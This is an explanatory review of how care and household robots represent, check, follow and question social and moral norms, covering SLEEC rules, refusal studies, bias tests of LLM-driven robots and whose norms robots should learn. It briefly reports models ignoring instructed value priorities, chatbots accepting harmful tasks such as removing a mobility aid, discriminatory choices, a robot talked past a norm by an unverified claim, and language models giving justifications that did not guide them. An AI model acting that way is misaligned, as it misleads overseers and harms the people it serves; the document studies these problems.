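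They express such choices as SLEEC rules, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. A rule has a trigger and a response, often with a deadline, and "unless" clauses for the exceptions. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* illustrates them with ALMI, a wheeled robot with an arm that helps a person with mild impairments to cook pasta and calls for help in an emergency. Three of its rules are, in paraphrase:

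- **R1:** At mealtime, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is busy; then remind them later.
- **R2:** If the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **R3:** If the user is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the user doesn't agree to it; then don't call for 4 minutes.

When several "unless" clauses in a rule apply, the last one takes precedence. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a robot that opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. If the user is both undressed and highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains because the distress clause comes last. The people who wrote the rule have ranked distress above privacy without assigning either a numerical weight.

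Rules from lawyers, nurses and engineers can easily clash, so researchers have built tools to check them. One tool, SLEEC-TK, turns the rules into a mathematical model of timed events and searches for pairs that conflict. It also finds redundant pairs, where obeying one rule always means obeying the other. For example, a rule to call within five minutes of a smoke alarm would be redundant given R2.

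ALMI's rules R2 and R3 can conflict. If the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, R2 requires a call by minute three, but R3 forbids one until minute four. The paper resolves the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute. But R3 then prevents a call for only a minute after the user refuses help, even when there is no smoke. Adding an "unless" clause about the smoke alarm would have interfered less with the user's wishes.

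LEGOS-SLEEC, the other tool, checks the whole set of rules together against the robot's purpose and what it must avoid. It found that ALMI could never call for help for an unconscious user, because the call required the user's agreement. The revised rule bans the call only if the user is responsive and doesn't agree. ALMI therefore needs a way to tell whether the user is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reaction. People could easily overlook a gap like this when reading the rules one at a time, so the check is useful even for a short list.

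The robot also has to obey the rules once it is running. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a separate program that monitors a robot and steers it back within its rules. They tested it in simulation and on a real robot, with nine rules for helping diabetic patients through diet and exercise, and found that it added almost no delay.

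Their format allows a deadline with a fallback, which suits the painkiller case. A home could write, "If the patient asks for a painkiller, get approval within one hour, otherwise give one dose." With the earlier weights, the penalty is 2 if approval arrives within the hour and 2 + 3 = 5 if it doesn't. Giving the drug at once would have carried a penalty of only 3. But under this rule the penalty never exceeds 5 however long the fault lasts, the robot doesn't have to predict anything, and the staff can read the rule. Someone still has to choose the fallback, and a later section discusses whom to consult.

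### What current models prefer

When a robot run by a vision-language model has neither weights nor rules for a conflict, the model's own tendencies determine what it does. Han, Kim and Jo (2026) measured these tendencies in *RobotValues*, using 8,707 household scenes. Each scene has a picture from the robot's viewpoint, a description of the situation and several possible actions that favour different values. In one, there is water on the hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot can mop the floor so that nobody slips, or try to comfort her.

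Han and colleagues tested ten fairly small models that roboticists use. When not told which value to put first, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and to neglect privacy. They then told each model which value to put first and checked whether it picked an action labelled with that value.

| Value the model was told to put first | Correct choices, ten models | Random choice |
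|---|---|---|
| Same as in its default choice | 65.3–79.7% | about 35% |
| Different from its default choice | 13.4–24.6% | about 20% |

The scores in the lower row suggest that the instruction had some effect and that the models weren't just guessing, since a model that ignored it would keep making its default choice and score close to zero. Still, the models usually kept to their defaults. Misunderstanding explains only part of this. Even when a model correctly identified the value behind an action, it chose correctly in only 15.9–29.3% of the conflicting cases, so a family that told such a robot to put privacy first in the bedroom couldn't rely on it to do so.

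After Han and colleagues fine-tuned one of the smallest models on part of the collection, its score in conflicting cases rose from 18.0% to 77.8% on scenes it hadn't seen. The same training raised its score on a separate set of questions about values only from 48.0% to 53.5%, so much of the improvement may be specific to the collection's scenes.

Language models wrote the scenes and labelled the actions, and an image generator drew the pictures, so some of the "correct" answers are debatable. Han and colleagues also didn't test the large closed models, so their results are weak evidence about robots that run on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may follow such instructions much better.

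### Norms that don't fit on one scale

Kasenberg and Scheutz's method assumes that enough of one kind of violation can always outweigh another, even when injuries have a weight of 40,000. If the vacuum robot couldn't warn anyone, leaving the glass forever would carry a penalty of 100 for the dirty floor, and vacuuming it would carry a penalty of 200. The robot would therefore leave the glass to protect itself if the expected number of injuries were below 100/40,000, or one in 400.

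Many people would object to trading a person's safety against a machine's repair bill. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, cites the dictum that "rights trump utility", and also doubts that a robot could obtain suitable numbers for every cost in time. Kasenberg and Scheutz mention a strict order of priority as a possible extension, in which no amount of dirt or damage could outweigh an injury. But a robot that strictly followed such an order could hardly serve hot tea, because doing so always carries some risk of a scald.

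Some conflicts are hard to settle with either weights or a strict ranking of norms. Suppose Mrs Ellis wants the robot to take her downstairs to a friend's memorial, but her doctor has told her to stay in bed. If her wish and the doctor's order weighed exactly the same, a tiny change, such as the memorial lasting five minutes longer, should settle the matter. But most people would still find the choice hard, which suggests that the two considerations were never equal amounts of the same thing. A planner that uses weights would still produce an answer, and it would look as precise as the one about the puddle.

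SLEEC rules cope better with this, because the people who write them can rank privacy above obedience in one rule and below it in another, without a scale that covers everything. They still have to choose in each case, since the checking tools can find a conflict between Mrs Ellis's wish and the doctor's order but can't decide which should give way. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) separates fixed constraints, such as safety, from values open to compromise, such as autonomy and privacy. That would keep Mrs Ellis in bed if the doctor's order counts as safety, though she might reasonably disagree that it does.

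*RobotValues* at least doesn't assume that one action in each scene is right. But it summarises a model's preferences with one score per value, averaged over thousands of scenes. A model that protected privacy in bathrooms and ignored it in kitchens could get the same score as one that was mildly careless about privacy everywhere.

### When the robot should ask

The robot may be able to phone Mrs Ellis's doctor, and if it can, it often shouldn't settle the conflict alone. But the weighted planner is already given the state of its world, the probabilities and the weights, so an answer can't change its plan, and asking only takes time. It would contact the supervisor only if a norm required approval.

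Asking a question can be worthwhile when the robot is unsure of something. Suppose approval will take two hours, and the patient's pain is equally likely to carry a penalty of 1 or 5 an hour. Without asking, the robot's best choice is to give the drug immediately, for a penalty of 3. If it asks how bad the pain is, it can wait when the pain is mild, for a penalty of 2, and give the drug when the pain is severe, for a penalty of 3. The average penalty is then 2.5, so asking is worthwhile if the bother of it adds less than 0.5. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave environments that the robot can't fully observe to future work.

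In SLEEC rules, asking can be one of the responses. De Sanctis and colleagues' exercise rule first has the robot encourage a patient who has done too few repetitions. If the robot has already done that, it asks on its screen how the patient is and what they would like. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it stops the session and alerts a nurse. This works well as long as the rule's writers foresaw the need. When the software can't resolve a conflict, Silva Junior and colleagues would have people decide, while the system is running if necessary, and record their reasons.

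Some actions in *RobotValues* are questions, such as asking the crying woman whether she would like the robot to sit with her. But a model told to put safety first gets credit for choosing that question only if it is labeled as safety. Each test also ends after one choice, so a robot can't ask the woman what she wants and then mop the floor.

The patient in pain is a hard case for any of these approaches because the robot cannot reach its supervisor. The supervisor could have prevented most of the difficulty by approving a single dose in advance for mornings when the connection fails, much as doctors prescribe painkillers to be taken "as needed". The robot could then relieve the pain without breaking either norm.

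## Refusing, objecting and giving reasons

The patient or the supervisor will want to know why the robot decided to wait before giving the painkiller, or not to wait. If the robot can't explain its decision, people can't tell whether it misjudged the pain or never noticed it, so they don't know what to correct.

People maintain norms by objecting when someone breaks one, and the offender responds by explaining, justifying or apologising. Voiklis and Malle argue in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation* that moral judgments guide how people regulate each other's behaviour, and that this regulation keeps the judgments fair and based on evidence. For example, a carer who accuses a visitor of opening someone else's letter has to withdraw the accusation when he shows her his own name on the envelope. A robot that misread the name and judged him silently would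 not be corrected. This is a good reason to count communication as part of moral competence.

### What a robot checks before it obeys

People mostly talk to robots to give them orders, so a robot's objections will often be refusals. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts an order:

1. **Knowledge:** it knows how to do the task.
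2. **Capacity:** it is physically able to do it.
3. **Priority and timing:** it can do it right now.
4. **Social role:** its relationship with the speaker obliges it to do it.
5. **Permissibility:** doing it would violate no norm.

Their software combines the last two in one rule:

obl(robot, X) ∧ ¬per(robot, ¬X) → goal(robot, X)

The robot adopts X as a goal if it has an obligation to do X and no permission to leave X undone. Whether it has an obligation depends on who gives the order. A supervisor can order most things, but only an administrator can order certain others. In a care home, any carer might send the robot for clean towels, while only the manager could tell it to unlock the medicine cabinet. In this early version, a single norm permits refusal, allowing the robot to leave undone anything that could harm someone, including itself.

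In the demonstration, a small Nao robot stands at the edge of a surface and a person tells it to walk forward. The exchange goes like this:

1. The software identifies the sentence as an order, finds a walking routine, and finds that the speaker's role obliges the robot to obey. It has no information about any danger, so it adopts the goal.
2. The walking routine starts by switching on the sonar sensors, which detect nothing to stand on. The goal fails, and the robot says that it can't walk forward because there is no support ahead.
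3. The person repeats the order. The missing support is now in the robot's memory, so the software works out that walking could harm the robot and that it may refuse. It doesn't adopt the goal this time, and the robot says, "But, it is unsafe."
4. The person promises to catch the robot. The software treats this as an exception to the rule about harm, and at the third order the robot walks.

The robot accepted what the person said without checking it. That may be fine at the edge of a table, but a visitor could get round a norm in the same way by claiming that the nurse had already agreed. Tan's robot made a similar mistake when it accepted a false claim about who owned a block.

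The order of the checks can also cause trouble, because the software looks for a suitable routine before it checks whether the action is permissible. If a robot had never learned to open envelopes and someone told it to open Mrs Ellis's post, it would say only that it didn't know how, without mentioning that it wasn't allowed to.

People want a robot that refuses a command to give the moral reason. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) showed 97 Americans videos in which someone tells a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person. The cup was empty or held water or hot coffee, which gave nine combinations of wrongness and difficulty. Each participant saw three combinations and chose one of four refusals for each.

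| What the refusal mentioned | Times chosen (of 291) |
|---|---|
| Only that it would be wrong | 132 |
| That it would be wrong, and how likely the robot was to fail | 126 |
| Only how likely the robot was to fail | 13 |
| No reason | 20 |

How wrong or difficult the request was made no real difference to these choices. Some participants thought mentioning the robot's poor aim weakened the moral point, while others hoped it would discourage people from asking again. But participants rated even the requests with the empty cup as fairly wrong (4.7 out of 7 on average), so we can't tell from these results what people want to hear when the offence is trivial.

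### A question that sounds like consent

When an order is ambiguous, a robot can ask what the speaker meant. In the 2010s, robot software typically produced such questions as soon as it detected the ambiguity, before checking whether the request was permissible. In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) give the example of a robot told to punch Sean. If it knows two people called Sean, it asks which one. Even if it then refuses to punch the one named, it has implied that it might have punched the other.

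They tested the effect of such questions on 58 Americans, who watched videos online. In the first video, a humanoid Pepper robot mentioned that a colleague's experiment had been running all night on one of two computers. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it. Half of them then watched someone tell the robot to knock over "the computer", and the robot asked whether to knock over the left one or the right one. The other half saw the same exchange about *inspecting* a computer. Everyone then gave the two ratings again.

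The participants' own ratings rose by about 1.03 standard deviations more in the first group than in the second (95% credible interval 0.49 to 1.60). The ratings of what the robot would think rose by about 1.04 standard deviations more. These effects are large, but the interval is wide, so the true size could be quite different.

The robot's question may not have caused these results. The first group also heard a person ask for the computer to be knocked over, and Jackson and Williams acknowledge that this alone could have made knocking it over seem more acceptable. Participants may also have concluded that the computers weren't important, in which case the norm against breaking valuable equipment was as strong as before.

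In their follow-up, *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2022), Jackson and Williams showed 80 people one of two videos in which a man alone in the office with Pepper makes the same request, telling it to steal the cash box. There are two cash boxes, and in one video the robot asks which one he means. In the other, it says that it can't steal either because stealing is forbidden. People who heard the question rated the theft as more permissible than those who heard the refusal. The ratings were 18.7 times as probable if the reply had the predicted effect as if it had none. For people's beliefs about what the robot considered permissible, this figure was about 12,900.

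This is strong evidence that the reply makes a difference. But nobody gave ratings before the video, so the question may have weakened the norm against stealing, or the refusal may have strengthened it. The first video also ended before the robot could refuse, although Jackson and Williams doubt that a later refusal would have removed the difference. Neither study tested whether people behaved differently afterwards.

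The remedy is to check every interpretation of an order before speaking. If all of them are forbidden, Jackson and Williams' software refuses them all. If only one is permissible, it assumes the speaker meant that one. When someone says "Get the vase" and the robot mustn't touch the fragile one, it fetches the plastic one and explains why it left the other. A language model interprets the whole request before replying, so it probably wouldn't ask which Sean to punch. A robot that uses a separate program to work out what "the computer" refers to could still make the mistake.

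### How harshly to refuse

Refusing an order on moral grounds implies that the person who gave it shouldn't have. In politeness theory, this threatens that person's *face*, the public image that people want to protect. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) proposed in *Tact in Noncompliance* that a refusal should threaten face in proportion to the offence.

In a test of this, 58 people watched videos of Pepper teaching two students to play Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call. The other then asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether the absent student's wallet has any money in it. The robot replies with a mild question about whether the student should be asking for this, or with a rebuke such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Every participant saw all four combinations of request and reply and rated each on several scales.

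Whether people found the robot too harsh, too direct or too polite depended on both the request and the reply, as one would expect if they wanted the refusal to fit the offence. Jackson and colleagues also report that badly matched refusals made the robot less likeable, but the evidence for this is weaker. The data favoured a statistical model of likeability that left out the match between request and refusal over one that included it, but only by about 1.5 to 1, which is hardly evidence either way.

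The researchers had also expected a rebuke to make the request seem less permissible than a mild question would. Instead, the data favoured the conclusion that only the request mattered, by about 5 to 1. So a robot may not have to be harsh to uphold a norm, as long as it objects. But participants judged each request twice, and some may have repeated their earlier answer.

People's expectations aren't always a good guide to how polite a robot should be. Hanson and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a robot may reinforce sexist stereotypes if it closely follows those expectations when it refuses orders.

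### Why proportion is hard to compute

Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, wrote a deliberately simple formula for choosing a remark about a violation, in order to show how much it leaves out. It gives the remark a value for each person who hears it, including the offender, and adds these values up. In slightly simplified notation, the value for one hearer is:

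(|A − B| − |A − C|) − I × F

A is how serious the offence is, B is how serious the hearer thinks it is, and C is how serious the remark makes it sound. The part in brackets therefore measures how much the remark corrects the hearer's view. F is the threat to the offender's face, and I is how much the offender cares about his image in front of this hearer.

Suppose a visitor opens a letter addressed to Mrs Ellis. The offence is a 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, but he thinks it is a 1. The robot can ask mildly whether the letter is his (C = 3, F = 1) or rebuke him (C = 6, F = 6). I is 0.5 for the visitor and 1 for Mrs Ellis, who already considers the offence a 6.

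| Remark | Visitor alone | Mrs Ellis also present |
|---|---|---|
| Mild question | 5 − 3 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 + (0 − 3 − 1) = −2.5 |
| Rebuke | 5 − 0 − 3 = 2 | 2 + (0 − 0 − 6) = −4 |

If saying nothing has a value of 0, the formula gives the wrong result. It has the robot rebuke the visitor when he is alone but keep quiet when Mrs Ellis is watching, even though the letter is hers. This is because the formula treats her only as another member of the audience, and her opinion needs no correcting.

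Wen and Williams point out that victims need separate treatment, but it isn't obvious what that treatment should be. The robot could protect Mrs Ellis from harm by speaking up, but it could also embarrass her if she would rather defend herself and it makes her look incapable of doing so.

The formula also treats an increase in audience from two people to twelve the same as one from 102 to 112, although the first probably makes a bigger difference to the loss of face. Some of the hearers may have done the same thing without knowing about the norm, and will feel criticised too.

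Embarrassment can even be useful. Elder (2023) explains in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships* that Confucian philosophy associates shame with moral development, whereas much English-language philosophy and psychology presumes that it is largely destructive. A designer could add shame to the formula as a benefit, but Wen and Williams warn that giving it too much weight could produce robots that look for opportunities to shame people in public.

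The formula also subtracts embarrassment from moral correction as if they had the same unit. In the example, doubling both values of F would make the mild question the better remark when the visitor is alone, and the formula does not determine which values are right. A language model may find a tactful sentence without calculating these values, because it has learned from text how people do it. The staff would then have no numbers to inspect and would have to judge the model's tact from what it says.

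### Explaining and justifying

An agent explains an action by saying why it acted, and justifies the action by also saying which norm or value the action upheld. Suppose the robot gave the painkiller without approval. It could explain this by saying, "The connection was down, so I couldn't ask." To justify it, the robot could say, "You were in severe pain, and relieving it mattered more than waiting for approval."

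Malle and Phillips (2023), as summarised by Hanson and colleagues, studied how people judge robots in dilemmas where both acting and not acting could violate a norm. Justifications based on moral principles reduced blame and preserved trust, but accurate explanations that stated only the cause did not.

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports a similar result from three experiments with 3,596 people. Justifications reduced disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even when people disagreed with the robot's choice. The paper proposes that people blame the robot for the particular violation but still appreciate its general ability to make trustworthy decisions. For example, a supervisor who would have waited for approval can see from the justification that the robot at least considered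 the need for approval.

A reason can also help when a robot refuses a request. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire, telling half the players "I'm busy" and the others that it first had to help someone evacuate the building. The players regularly rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10.

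| Average trust | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The reason did little to reduce the initial disappointment, but trust then recovered almost completely. On a longer questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, trust fell by nearly the same amount in both groups (6.4 and 5.8 points), so the benefit is less certain than it appears in the table. The message about the evacuation was both an explanation and a justification, and "I'm busy" is rather curt, so the experiment can't show which difference between the messages mattered.

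When the robot has no justification, it can still apologise or make amends. In the laboratory study *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf compared apology, denial and compensation after a robot had damaged people's trust. Denial made people more uncomfortable than the other two, whether the robot had shown a lack of competence or of integrity.

A language model can justify a choice with a norm that didn't guide it. These results make that problem more serious, because if justifications are good at restoring trust, they can restore it when the robot doesn't deserve it. The robots in Webb's and Hanson's experiments spoke prepared lines, so those experiments couldn't test whether people would detect a false reason. A care home would need a separate record of what information the robot had and which norms it applied, so that staff could check the robot's stated reasons against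 it.

### Should a robot correct people?

Wen and Williams want robots to have a good influence on people's conduct, but they worry about "norm policing". Robots that point out violations could become surveillance machines, or tools that the police and other state authorities misuse. In a care home, residents would live with a machine that watches them all day and comments on what they do.

Such a robot might also lack the social pressure that makes people careful about blaming others. *Who is responsible?* (2025) describes blame as harmful to the person who blames as well as to the offender. Blaming someone wrongly can do the blamer serious social harm, so people usually want evidence first. A robot has no friendships to lose, so its designers would have to make it cautious in some other way. The models in NormGym inferred many norms that didn't exist, which suggests that the robot would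 need to be very cautious.

A robot can also do harm by staying silent about a violation. Hanson and colleagues cite recent research in which people of different ages and professions thought it critical to respond to violations, because this helps both offenders and bystanders learn. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a robot in a rescue, military or police team could strengthen the team's ethical standards, though it might first have to earn enough trust to be allowed to monitor them.

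Jackson and Williams's experiments on clarification support having robots refuse wrong requests, but they offer little support for having robots correct people unasked. In the experiments, somebody had asked the robot to do something wrong. If a visitor tells the robot to open Mrs Ellis's letter, it has to respond somehow, and a response that sounds willing may make opening the letter seem more acceptable. Refusing him involves no surveillance, because he brought the matter to the robot himself. The experiments didn't test a robot that saw someone do something wrong and said nothing.

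The case for speaking up unasked is strongest when someone could get hurt. Malle and Scheutz, who otherwise want robots to hold back some criticism, make an exception for safety. The case is also fairly strong when the person affected can't object, such as when Mrs Ellis is asleep while the visitor opens her post. Even then, the robot can start by asking whether the letter is for her, which lets the visitor explain that she asked him to read it to her. Reporting him to the staff is harder to defend, because he can't answer a report he never hears about.

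## Whose norms a robot should learn

A robot that objects to violations helps maintain a community's norms, including any unjust ones. The definition of norm competence does not require the norms to be good, so a perfectly norm-competent robot would fit smoothly into a cruel community.

### The segregated waiting room

In the 1930s, many railway stations in the American South had separate waiting rooms for white and Black passengers. Nearly everyone followed the rule, and anyone who didn't risked arrest or violence. Prevalence and demand were both very high, so the rule was a strong norm by Malle and colleagues' definition.

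The rule can count as a norm under this definition even if the Black passengers never demanded it and followed it only out of fear. The definition requires only a "sufficient number" of people, without specifying how many or which ones. Suppose that 70 of 100 regular passengers are white and 60 of them insist on the rule, while none of the 30 Black passengers do. Then 60% of the community demands the rule and practically everyone follows it. We could exclude the rule by requiring every affected group to endorse a norm, but then the definition would describe the station badly. A newcomer needs to know about this rule because breaking it is dangerous. The definition correctly identifies the norms a community has, but it doesn't determine whether a robot should follow them.

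The usual ways of learning norms would make the robot's position worse. A passenger who hates the rule but obeys it looks the same on camera as one who approves of it. The disapproval the robot learned from would come almost entirely from people who wanted segregation. If a Black passenger sat down in the white waiting room as a protest, the angry reactions would make the robot more confident that the norm existed.

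Milder cases could easily arise in a care home. Suppose the residents have an unwritten rule that the cleaners, most of whom are immigrants, don't sit in the common room. A robot serving tea that had learned this rule well would skip a cleaner who had sat down there for a minute, or politely ask her to move.

### What language models bring with them

A robot that runs on a language model also brings attitudes from the model's training text, before it meets anyone in the home. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested how these attitudes could affect a robot's choices. They followed an existing control method in which software gives the model a description of the situation and a list of possible actions. The model calculates how probable each action is as a continuation of the text, and the robot takes the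 most probable one.

Researchers prompted GPT-3.5 and the small open model Mistral 7B with tasks such as choosing a facial expression, deciding how far to stand from someone, and picking one of two people to help with the laundry. They inserted descriptions such as "a woman", "a blind person" or "a Nigerian person" into the prompts and compared the results.

The table shows how GPT-3.5 chose between two people. A positive number means the model favoured the man, or the nondisabled person, by that many percentage points on average.

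| Task | Man over woman | Nondisabled over disabled person |
|---|---|---|
| Ask to carry a heavy box | 32 | 98 |
| Ask to cook dinner | −11 | 67 |
| Ask to do the laundry | −42 | 66 |
| Ask to serve coffee | 14 | 27 |
| Ask to take notes | −14 | 30 |
| Help with luggage in a hotel | −43 | −97 |

GPT-3.5's responses favoured helping disabled people but not asking them for help, even when the disability didn't affect the task. It chose a sad expression for blind and paralysed people, but happiness or surprise for most others. Mistral chose disgust for Iraqi, Christian, Muslim and Jewish people. GPT-3.5 predicted that a "Gypsy" person's office would be dirty but didn't predict this for a "Romani" person, although both words refer to the same group. It presumably learned this difference from the contemptuous way people often use "Gypsy".

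The laundry result comes closest to a discriminatory norm, since many communities have expected women to do the washing and criticised those who didn't. The disgust is better described as a prejudice. Either could harm care home residents, who would see the robot's face several times a day.

In a second test, Hundt and colleagues gave four chatbots from December 2023 a list of 31 harmful tasks and asked whether each task was acceptable. Each chatbot accepted between one and ten of the tasks. All four accepted taking away a person's mobility aid without permission, which would leave a wheelchair user stranded.

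No robot moved in either test, and each chatbot judged the acceptability of each task only once. The first test also gave the model a personal description that a robot might not have, and Hundt and colleagues decided for themselves which answers counted as harmful. Still, the results show that a robot controlled this way could discriminate without anyone intending it. According to Lindahl (2025), in an article on Carnegie Mellon University's website, the paper calls for independent safety certification like that used in aviation.

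The models are now old, and the direction of bias can differ between models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models on matched job applications. GPT-3.5 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, while the thirteen newer models either showed no gap or favoured Black applicants by up to 3.01 points. We therefore can't assume that a current model would share GPT-3.5's bias.

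Newer models have their own biases, though. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the faces in photographs of people at work but kept the clothes and background the same. Five vision-language models still treated demographic groups differently, for instance when recommending salaries. A robot with a camera could thus discriminate without receiving a written description of anyone. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) reports biased route planning when a robot's instructions included people's age and origin, as in "Mary, 55 years old, American".

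In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), Alexander, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 play characters from different groups and make everyday choices, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. They collected 506 situations in which the choices differed by race, gender or political views. Because they searched for such situations and discarded the rest, the number doesn't measure how common the bias is. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

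### Who could correct the norms

Malle and colleagues trust the community to make up for bad teachers. This works when bad teachers are the exception, because other people will probably correct the robot. The approach also leaves a community in charge of its own customs and lets the robot keep up when those customs improve. But at the station, most of the community are bad teachers. If a robot sent every passenger to the nearest free seat, the people who wanted segregation would correct it, firmly and consistently, until it learned to segregate.

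Designers could instead consult the people a norm affects. Wen and Williams suggest participatory design, in which members of a community help determine which norms apply in which situations. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* describes how the team behind ALMI, the robot that helps with cooking, chose its uses together with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. In the care home, the cleaners could object in a private conversation to a rule they would never challenge in front of the residents.

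However, someone has to think of inviting the cleaners, and the people consulted may share the prejudice. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 Americans to compare pairs of their cases and choose which more urgently needed a review for bias. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look too fearful, but another thought it was realistic. Participants often judged a difference by whether it seemed plausible, so they could fail to criticize stereotypes they believed.

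Another option is to give the robot some fixed limits that override anything it learns. If one limit forbids treating people worse because of their origin, the robot could not learn to refuse the cleaners tea for that reason, even if people in the common room frowned when it served them. Designers can draw such limits from human-rights documents, laws and professional codes.

Law alone isn't enough, because the law required separate rooms at the segregated station. Moral principles can take precedence over the law, but they are open to interpretation. Defenders of segregation also claimed to accept equality, under the slogan "separate but equal". A rule of identical treatment would fail too. Hundt and colleagues point out that it would be unfair to give a toddler and an adult the same amount of food, and that some disabled people need more of a robot's time than others. The ban therefore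 has to separate relevant differences from irrelevant ones, and which differences are relevant often depends on the situation. Malle and Scheutz also consider it impossible to program the whole network of human norms in advance, so any fixed list will have gaps.

The robot could fill some of these gaps by questioning norms. If it noticed that the rule against cleaners sitting down in the common room burdens people who had no say in it, it might ask the manager why the rule exists. Many moral reforms began with people who questioned what nearly everyone else accepted, and a robot that could never question norms would always side with the majority.

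A robot's doubts about a norm would come from the same training that gave GPT-3.5 its views about laundry. If one company's model ran robots in thousands of homes, which is possible, its opinions would influence the norms of all those communities in the same way. This is a real concern because Jackson and Williams's experiments suggest that a robot's reply can affect what people consider permissible. A robot can question a norm fairly safely by asking the manager, since people still make the decision, but nothing will change if the manager likes the rule.

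A sensible design would probably combine these methods. A short list of fixed limits could prevent the worst discrimination, consultation could reveal objections people don't dare raise in public, and ordinary learning could handle the chairs. Even this combination would not have been safe at the station in the 1930s, because the people with the power to write the list would have put segregation on it.

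### Disagreement at home and between cultures

Most disagreements about norms involve no such injustice. Wen and Williams note that even people from the same culture hold different moral and social beliefs because they have lived different lives. They want a robot to recognise when to seek common ground and when to leave a difference alone.

If Mrs Ellis likes the robot to use her title and her neighbour prefers his first name, the robot can store a separate norm for each. Separate norms won't work if one resident wants it to say grace aloud before lunch and another at the same table objects. Following the majority would make the same person give way at every meal. The robot could offer a moment of silence instead, but it should probably ask the residents to decide, since they have to live with the result.

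Roboticists often use nationality as a substitute for culture. Hundt and colleagues criticise a common tool for this, Hofstede's dimensions, which score each country on traits such as individualism. Software can use these scores to adjust a robot's behaviour. A national average might be a reasonable first guess about how close to stand, but it ignores subcultures and encourages stereotypes. A robot would usually do better to notice whether the person in front of it steps back. Replacing the scores with a language model's guesses doesn't remove the stereotypes, as the disgusted expressions showed.

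Haas and colleagues want tests that separate moral competence from mere performance, and they count moral pluralism among the main difficulties in testing language models. People in different places disagree about moral questions, often for defensible reasons, so a test with one right answer per question could penalise a model for adapting to the people it serves. But a test that accepted every local answer would give full marks to a robot that had learned the norms of a segregated station.

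One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the people a norm burdens would accept it if they could safely refuse. Most guests who take off their shoes in a Japanese home would accept the norm, but the Black passengers wouldn't. The test isn't perfect, because people can get used to unjust treatment and accept it.

### Duties that come with a role

In Confucian ethics, many duties come from relationships. A daughter, for example, owes her mother things she doesn't owe a neighbour. Qin Zhu, Tom Williams and Ruchen Wen have applied Confucian ideas to robots. In a role-based approach, designers first identify the robot's role in relation to each person it deals with, then derive its duties from that role.

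Wen and Williams propose a formula for choosing a remark about a violation. A fuller version adds a penalty for dishonesty, which means making the offence sound more or less serious than it is. The weight of this penalty could depend on the robot's role, and be higher for a teacher than for a tour guide. Suppose an offence is a 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a gentle remark makes it sound like a 3. The remark loses 0.3 points for each hearer if the weight is 0.1, but 3 points if the weight is 1, so a robot teacher with the higher weight would have much more reason to be frank.

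If the robot is the cleaners' colleague, that role also gives it a reason to offer them tea that doesn't depend on what the residents demand. But a role can be as unjust as any other norm. A porter at the segregated station had the job of keeping the rooms separate, and some traditional Confucian relationships are unequal, such as those between ruler and subject or husband and wife.

People may also hesitate to give a robot a role in the full sense. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) studied how people judge human and machine decisions about a lethal military strike. People less readily saw the machines as part of a social structure, which seemed to explain why they assigned blame and justified decisions differently for machines and humans. A nurse can justify following a doctor's order by pointing to her role in the hospital, but a patient's family might not accept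 the same justification from a robot.

### Whether people apply the same norms to robots

Researchers have mostly compared moral judgments of humans and robots using dilemmas in which an agent can sacrifice one person to save several others. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) ran two online experiments with 316 people in total, some of whom judged a human and some a robot. According to the summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, people found it more permissible for the robot than for the human to sacrifice one person to save four, and far fewer called the robot's sacrifice wrong. They blamed the human considerably more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot almost equally for either.

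In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found a larger difference in three later studies. People blamed robots more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed humans more for acting. Their judgments of robots that looked more human were closer to their judgments of humans.

The extra freedom to act has limits. In the 2015 dilemma, the one person died as a side effect of saving the four. Scheutz and Malle also tested a version in which the agent used the one person as a means of saving the others. People judged this worse than doing nothing, whether the agent was a human or a robot.

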